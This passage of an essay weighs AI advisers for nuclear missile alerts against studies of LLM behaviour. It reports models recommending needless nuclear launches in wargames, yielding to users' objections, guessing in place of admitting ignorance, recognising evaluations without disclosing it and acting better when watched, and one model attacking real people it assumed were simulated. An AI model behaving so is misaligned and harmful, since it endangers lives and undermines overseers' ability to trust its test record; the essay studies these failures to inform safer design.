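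A rate under 2% can't be compared directly with Payne's 95%, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 moves. If every move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include one. An adviser that officers consulted repeatedly during a long crisis would also have many chances to give bad advice.

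Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the title of "strategic advisor" but told them that their leaders expected to win. The models advised the only nuclear power in a two-country game on its last move, when a nuclear launch would guarantee victory without risk of retaliation. In one version, the country was certain to win without launching. In English, GPT-5.2 still recommended a launch in all 30 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When the country would otherwise lose, even Opus recommended launching in 90% of runs.

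Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons. The game framing probably made the models more likely to choose to launch. The refusals suggest that an AI might refuse to advise at all in a real alert, which would leave the officers with only their other instruments.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its behaviour differed enormously between them.

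| Test | Role of GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Reached the tactical-use band in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader | Reached the tactical-use band in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser in a range of crises | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Adviser told to win against a defenceless enemy | Recommended a launch in every English run |

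It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model is cautious without specifying its role and instructions. This also applies to older results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which five models were also players, each running an imaginary country, and none de-escalated over 14 simulated days.

These tests measured what the models would do or recommend, which depends on both their reading of the evidence and their willingness to take risks. None of them required a model to say whether an attack was really under way. A model that recommended waiting in every scenario would look restrained, but its advice to wait would be of little use because it wouldn't depend on the evidence. To find out whether a model can recognise false alarms, researchers would have to give it a mixture of real and false alerts and count how often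 it gets each kind wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also all released more capable models than the ones tested.

### Whether the advice is stable

Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers to the same question all agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers had set the models to vary their wording and had shuffled the order of the options, but neither should change good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it still recommended nuclear use.

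The recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or strike an average of 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different forces and policies. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike had less effect, adding at most eight percentage points.

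Language made a much larger difference in Touchent's test. When the launch was pointless, Claude Sonnet recommended it in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up experiment, the prompt stayed in English but included an instruction to reason in either English or Japanese. The model recommended launching in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English, up from 40% without the instruction, and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The makers of a nuclear adviser could easily add such an instruction without suspecting that it affected the advice.

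### Giving way to the user

An AI that calls an alert false will face objections from officers who trust their sensors. Language models are prone to *sycophancy*, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 15%. Objections that cited a source were the most likely to make them abandon a right answer, and an officer disputing a "false alarm" report could cite satellite and radar data.

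The models in that study date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Changing an answer is also sometimes correct. If an officer gives the AI new information, such as a radar track, it should take the attack more seriously. The problem is when an AI changes its answer without new information.

The earlier invented example shows how this would make the AI less useful. In that example, the AI with independent data dismissed 342 of 380 false alarms and 95 of 1,900 real ones. Suppose officers object to every dismissal, and the AI gives way half the time, whether or not the alarm is real. It would then stand by its dismissal of only 171 false alarms. A dismissal it stood by would still lower the probability of an attack to 22%. But its agreement that an attack was real would be weaker evidence, because some of that agreement would come from giving way. After the AI agreed, the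 probability of an attack would be 90%, down from 98%.

People seem to prefer AI advice that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 1,604 people considered personal conflicts with the help of an AI. A sycophantic AI made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

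Real missile alerts are so rare that armed forces would have to choose an AI largely on how officers rated it in exercises. Officers have strong reasons to want the truth, and a missile alert is very different from a quarrel with a friend. But if officers also prefer agreement, their ratings would favour an AI that confirmed what the sensors showed. That AI would fail when the sensors were wrong, which is the situation for which Sankaran wanted one.

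### Admitting ignorance

An adviser should also admit when it cannot tell whether an alert is real. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something similar with factual questions. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it did not know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

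The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so it doesn't measure how many the model can answer. A model that answered almost nothing correctly would score 0% if it declined to answer every other question. Judging an alert also differs from answering factual questions, and nobody has shown that a model that declines to guess at facts will also decline to guess about alerts. Still, the rates ranged from 4% to 59%, so frequent guessing is not inevitable for these models.

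An AI adviser's reports can become much less informative if it guesses when it has no useful information. Suppose the independent AI has no useful information in 40% of real alerts and 40% of false ones. If it reports this in those cases, its "false alarm" reports keep their full value and lower the probability of an attack from 83% to 22%. If it guesses at random instead, a "false alarm" report lowers the probability only to 61%, because officers cannot tell which reports are guesses.

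### Knowing that it is a test

All of this evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

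A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring whether its behaviour changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic reported little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

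Some research suggests that awareness of being tested makes models look better than they are. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. Evaluators also can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

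Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. By that standard, evaluators should not dismiss the launches in Payne's and Touchent's games just because the models knew they were playing.

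Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the AI suspects it is being tested, which is a serious problem for an AI that earns officers' trust in exercises. If an AI makes no serious mistakes in 200 exercises, evaluators can normally be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1.5%. But if it suspected a test in 96% of them, that leaves only eight in which it did not, and eight exercises without a serious mistake are compatible with an error rate as high as 31%. That upper limit is pessimistic because it ignores the other 192 exercises, in which the AI may have behaved just as it would have in a real alert.

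An AI's record in exercises misleads officers only if the AI can tell exercises from real alerts. An AI that mistook a real alert for an exercise would presumably give advice of the same quality as before. But a real alert would come with live data, unscheduled activity and frightened people asking questions, and a capable model might well notice the difference. Officers would then be judging its advice by a record from a different situation, with no way of knowing whether it had become more or less cautious.

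## Designing an adviser whose warnings deserve weight and receive it

Officers may never learn enough from an AI's record in exercises about how it would behave in a real alert. Its designers can still make decisions depend less on trust in the AI by choosing when people see its advice, what evidence appears beside it, and what has to happen when it contradicts the other instruments. Researchers have tested several of these choices, though mostly on medical and everyday decisions.

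### Judging before seeing the advice

Usually, a person sees the AI's recommendation and then accepts or rejects it. In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, one person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges independently, makes the decision.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, calculate the tree's accuracy by adding up the ways it can reach the right answer. Either the first person and the AI are both right, or only one of them is and the second person gives the same answer. If people are right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is

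$$ha + h(1-a)h + (1-h)ah$$

If the people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the tree is right 64% + 12.8% + 12.8% = 89.6% of the time.

Showing someone the advice works less well because people seldom change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that when people's own answers differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. At those rates, a person with advice in the same example would be right 82.2% of the time, barely better than the 80% they would get alone.

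The tree's real advantage is smaller than this example suggests, because people and AI tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers used ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. They simulated the tree by combining the AI's answers with answers from people who had not seen the AI's. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

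| When the AI contradicted the first person | Share of all cases | Final answer right, tree | Final answer right, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 47% | 80% |

The AI contradicted the first person in about 34 of every 100 cases. The tree got about 21 of these 34 right, while people who saw the AI's advice got 17 or 18 right. The tree sided with the AI more often than those people did, whether or not the AI was right. At these rates, the tree does better than they do only if the AI is right in at least 47% of disagreements.

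In the invented missile example, the AI with independent data is right 78% of the time when it dismisses an alarm from one set of sensors, but only about 4% of the time when a radar also shows an attack. The tree would therefore suit a dispute over a single satellite report better than one with the whole warning system. But this comparison counts all errors equally, and launching on a false alarm may be so much worse than waiting that officers should follow the AI's dissent even when such dissents are usually wrong.

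The second officer must also be able to disagree with the first. If both look at the same display, and the second accepts 90% of the false alarms that fool the first, the tree will uphold only one in ten of the AI's correct dismissals in those cases. This worry is realistic, because in five of the six datasets in Berger and colleagues' original test, people's answers were more like each other's than like the machine's. The tree still beat a majority vote of three people in all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 points and with 28–44% fewer human judgments, but it never beat the machine alone.

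The AI's makers can choose which mistakes the tree tends to make by adjusting how readily the AI reports an attack. Suppose each officer accepts 90% of real alarms and 20% of false ones, and all errors are independent.

| Who judges the alarm | Real alarms accepted | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 90% | 20% |
| Tree with an AI that always reports "false alarm" | 81% | 4% |
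| Tree with an AI that always reports "real attack" | 99% | 36% |
| Tree with the independent AI from the earlier example | 98% | 7% |

If an AI always urges restraint, the decision tree becomes a rule that two officers must both believe the alarm, which a commander could adopt without an AI. The independent AI lets through a few more false alarms than this rule but misses far fewer attacks.

The tree's main drawback is the extra staff time, since it needed a second person in 20–49% of cases in the ten datasets. Using it unchanged in a nuclear alert would also be reckless, because if the first officer and the AI both accept an alarm, nobody else looks at it. For a launch, a second officer should judge the alarm whether or not the first officer and the AI agree.

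### Tiebreakers who can see the AI's answer

The people in those datasets did not know their answers would settle a dispute with a machine. Breast screening provides a more realistic test. In the UK's national programme, two specialists read each mammogram, and arbitration settles disagreements about whether to recall the woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with a Google AI in the records of 45,602 women. Pairs of readers who could see the AI's assessment then arbitrated.

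The new arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers, but arbitration removed most of what the AI had added. The first reader or the AI had flagged 34% of the cancers that the programme found only at the next screening round, three years later, but only 8% were still flagged after arbitration. In total, the pairs overruled the AI in 93 cases that turned out to be cancer.

The readers had good reason to be sceptical. The published rates imply that arbitration cancelled roughly 3,900 unnecessary recalls and only about 120 correct ones. The AI's correct warnings were rare, and the readers could not reliably tell them from the false ones. Here the AI's disputed advice was to order more tests, so scepticism led to missed cancers.

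Replacing the second reader cut reading time by an estimated 40% but increased the number of arbitrations by 53%. Another evaluation, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, reports a 60% increase in arbitration reads.

### Right advice for the wrong reasons

Some of the advice that Warren and colleagues' readers overruled was less useful than it seems. Experts had marked the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84. A reader who checked the place the AI marked would have found no cancer there, so rejecting the correct recommendation was reasonable.

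An AI that assesses missile alerts could fail in the same way. Suppose it correctly calls an alert false but attributes it to sunlight reflecting off clouds, when the cause is a faulty chip. An officer who checks the weather and finds no clouds may conclude that the attack is real. Giving a reason lets people check the advice, but a wrong reason can discredit a correct warning. The AI should therefore report its confidence that the alert is false separately from its confidence about the cause.

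People also care whether an adviser shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' responses to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's party or prepare for a presentation. Participants most often said they would consult the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. It received 40% of the choices, compared with 31% for an adviser that matched both their values and their likely decision, and 29% for one that matched only the decision.

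This fits Kydd's argument that a mediator who shares your aims is credible when urging restraint. A president might listen to an AI that accepted the goal of deterring an attack but argued that launching now would not serve that goal. The support is modest, though, because the dilemmas had no correct answer and participants only chose an adviser and did not have to act on its advice.

Explaining factual advice does not reliably help people judge it. When Berger and colleagues compared the tree with advice that came with explanations, the tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 tests. It was less accurate in three, all from a task in which unaided people did little better than chance.

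### Showing which sources disagree

An adviser could also show what it concludes from each kind of data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. An AI gave an overall verdict on each car, and half the participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

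| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agree: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Sources agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Sources disagree: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Sources disagree: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the sources agree made people follow the AI more, even when it was wrong, while seeing them disagree made almost no difference. It was reasonable to find agreement reassuring, since it is usually evidence that an answer is right, and participants got no feedback showing that it meant nothing here. But both verdicts came from the same AI model, so they could easily share its mistakes.

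Written explanations increased correct decisions by about three percentage points, mainly because people followed correct advice more often. The explanations did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice. Participants who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts were right 67% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the AI.

In a missile alert, visible agreement could be more dangerous than visible disagreement. If an AI designed to find innocent explanations finds none, officers may treat that as further confirmation of the attack. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about reliability. A nuclear display could also note when the AI and a satellite rely on the same infrared data, so that officers count that evidence only once. Nobody has tested whether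 such a note would work.

### Feedback and remedies for aversion

People may need to learn how their decisions turned out before explanations become useful. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, *g* was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

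A plausible reason is that people can learn from an explanation what the AI relied on, and from feedback whether relying on it works. But the evidence is thin. Only 10 of the 74 studies provided feedback, none varied it experimentally, and the interval for the favourable combination includes zero. The typical study also gave participants 30 cases in a single session, with no practice. Officers could train for years, but their feedback would come from simulated attacks.

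*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combines 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use algorithms. The remedies had a modest average effect (0.23), but those that changed the setting in which people used the algorithm had a larger one (0.55). Promising approaches include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

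Accepting an AI's dissents more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. If a remedy raises acceptance of correct and incorrect dissents equally, it produces more right decisions only when more than half the dissents are correct. In the missile example, it would help with alarms from one set of sensors but not with alarms confirmed by radar. Telling officers that their colleagues like the AI would give them no evidence about whether missiles were coming.

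### An adviser for missile alerts

The AI would need data that the sensors lack, which might include intelligence about whether the enemy's other forces were preparing for war. This is close to Sankaran's idea of looking beyond purely technical evidence. Such data would be expensive to collect, might arrive too late, and would give an enemy something else to falsify. Officers should also record their own assessments before they see the AI's, so that they do not adopt its errors.

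To judge how much weight the AI's advice deserves, decision-makers would need a published record of how often it dismissed real attacks and how often it accepted false alarms. This record would be hard to build because few false alarms exist, and the AI's makers cannot fairly test it on the ones they used to train it. If the makers set aside 20 false alarms for testing and the AI correctly dismissed 18, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of dismissing false alarms would be 68% to 99%.

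Commanders could also agree beforehand what happens after a dissent, as aviation authorities did for conflicts between TCAS and controllers. For example, a dissent could require staff to recheck a particular sensor, bring in a second officer who had not heard the first one's opinion, and delay any launch by a few minutes, with the length set in advance. The second officer's independence matters because Skitka's pairs, who watched the same instruments together, did no better than individuals.

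With the error rates in the invented example, this rule would delay the response to 5% of real attacks and 90% of false alarms. The AI's dissent would allow time for another check even if officers gave its advice little weight. But in the 5% of real attacks where the response was delayed, the country might lose forces that it could otherwise have launched. A fixed time limit on the delay would cap the damage that a faulty or hacked AI could do.

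Finally, officers would need practice with the AI's failures. A single failure in training stopped Tao's participants from following a bad recommendation to strike, but they saw only one kind of error. Exercises should also include cases where the AI wrongly dismisses an attack and cases where it is right and every sensor is wrong, and officers should learn the outcome each time. If instructors made the AI fail in half of the exercises, officers might conclude that it fails that often in real use, so instructors should also tell them its measured error rates.

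In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) recommends simplifying a wargame so that researchers can repeat it dozens or hundreds of times while varying one feature, such as whether players have an AI adviser. Researchers could test these arrangements this way, comparing games with and without the rule about dissent to see whether it prevented launches on false alarms and how often it kept a player from responding to a real attack.

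### What testing can establish

Suppose testers run 59 simulated attacks and the AI recognises all of them. If it missed 5% of attacks on average, the chance of it recognising all 59 would be $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. If the AI missed one attack, they would need 93 simulations in total to reach the same conclusion.

Justifying belief in the AI over several instruments would require much larger tests. The table shows the probability that an attack is real after the AI dismisses it, assuming the AI's rate of missing real attacks is at the upper limit established by each test and it correctly dismisses 90% of false alarms.

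| Simulated attacks without a miss | Miss rate is below | Probability of attack, one alarm | Probability of attack, radar confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 22% | 96% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% | 84% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 35% |

When the radar and the other sensors all indicated an attack, an AI's dissent could bring the probability of an attack below 50% only if the AI had already recognised about 1,600 simulated attacks in a row. Software can run that many simulations, but the result applies only to attacks like the simulated ones. Thousands of variations on one scenario might reveal little more than a single test would. The people who write the simulations have to guess what a real attack would look like, and the AI could fail wherever they guessed wrong.

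The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests and in reality, which is doubtful because models often recognise tests. If the makers correct the AI after a miss, they need new simulations, because passing the old ones would show only that they had fixed those particular failures.

### Proposals for AI decision advice

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory research note, proposes text for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Under this text, an AI would consider whether the decision process suits the stakes, including whether the user should be deciding quickly, alone or with the information they have. It would also suggest options beyond yes or no, raise ethical concerns openly, state any disagreement directly without lecturing, and leave the decision to the user.

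One example concerns the head of an AI company whose safety team recommends a pause because it cannot rule out that a new model is deceptive. The ideal response suggests a 90-day pause with criteria for resuming, contacting rival companies to check whether they are really pressing ahead, and bringing in the board and outside auditors. It also asks under what conditions the company would ever pause. In the note's tests of this and other scenarios, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly analysed the question in detail and seldom challenged how the person was deciding.

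This is one person's view of good advice, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions. Questions about the process would be most useful before a crisis, since a president with ten minutes needs an estimate first. Under the draft, the AI should also consider how receptive the user is and hold back points that might seem preachy. The bar for raising concerns is lower when the stakes are high, but an AI could still give the fewest warnings to the leaders who need them most.

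In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber proposes giving governments and the public trustworthy AI advisers with shared methods for finding the truth. He is worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. If such an explosion really was dangerous, he argues, the advisers would warn against it. Everyone would know that others were getting the same advice, which would make it easier to stop together.

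Goldhaber insists that nobody should build the advisers to promote a particular policy, because that would destroy the trust they depend on. Kydd found the same problem with mediators who only want peace. Rivals might also find a warning more credible if it came from shared methods they could check than if it came from a competitor with an interest in slowing them down.

But advisers that reason in the same way can all make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. Believing the warning also might not stop a race if the competitors still expected the winner to take nearly everything. Goldhaber himself notes that advisers might flatter their users, that it might be too hard to verify that their advice was wise, and that the companies building them would have a reason to play down catastrophic risks. Trustworthy advisers might also take longer to build than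 merely capable ones.

### Objections

An enemy who knew that the AI's dissent would delay a launch would have a reason to provoke that dissent. Suppose the enemy could make real attacks look so much like false alarms that the AI dismissed 90% of both. A dismissal would then carry no information, so the probability of an attack would stay at 83%, but officers who relied on the AI's published record would estimate it at 22%. To reduce this risk, armed forces could publish the AI's error rates but keep its data sources secret. They could also set a short limit on the delay, which would reduce what the enemy could gain. A country whose submarines could retaliate after a first strike would have less to fear from waiting. The current system is also open to deception, since anyone who could fake an attack might provoke a launch.

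Leaders might also choose an AI that agreed with them, and sycophantic models would make this easy. Park and colleagues' participants were most willing to consult an adviser that disagreed with their likely decision. When they chose advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted 12.9 percentage points away from that adviser and toward one that matched both their values and their decision, although neither was then significantly more popular than the other. It would be safer for an independent body to choose the AI and test whether it contradicts officers when they are wrong. Calvert's argument implies that a leader inclined to act could still reasonably want an AI with a similar leaning, but only if it sometimes objected.

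Another danger is that officers who trust an AI adviser will start deferring to it. Rautenbach cites reports that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target from Lavender, a system that generated target lists in Gaza. The figure comes from six unnamed intelligence officers and remains largely unverified. If officers deferred to an AI that assessed alerts, they might stop investigating any alarm it dismissed, or treat its agreement as permission to launch. Requiring officers to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's would help, as would a rule that the AI's disagreement with an alarm can only trigger more checks and never close the alert. But if the AI were nearly always right, officers could come to treat recording their own judgment as a formality.

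The most cautious response is to keep AI out of nuclear decisions altogether. The case for this is strong at the presidential level, where an alert has already passed many checks, no AI has a record with real attacks, and current models' advice changes with their instructions. Even if AI in nuclear command is all but inevitable, as Rautenbach thinks, that is not a reason to have it advise the president. But excluding an AI adviser would not remove the AI that already helps process warning data, or correct that AI's mistakes.

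Armed forces could run an AI silently on every alert and compare its verdicts with the outcomes afterwards. This would let them learn more without delaying a launch or exposing anyone to bad advice. If possible threats led to conferences as often as they did in 1979 and 1980, the trial would record the AI's response to about a hundred false warnings a year, but to no real attacks.
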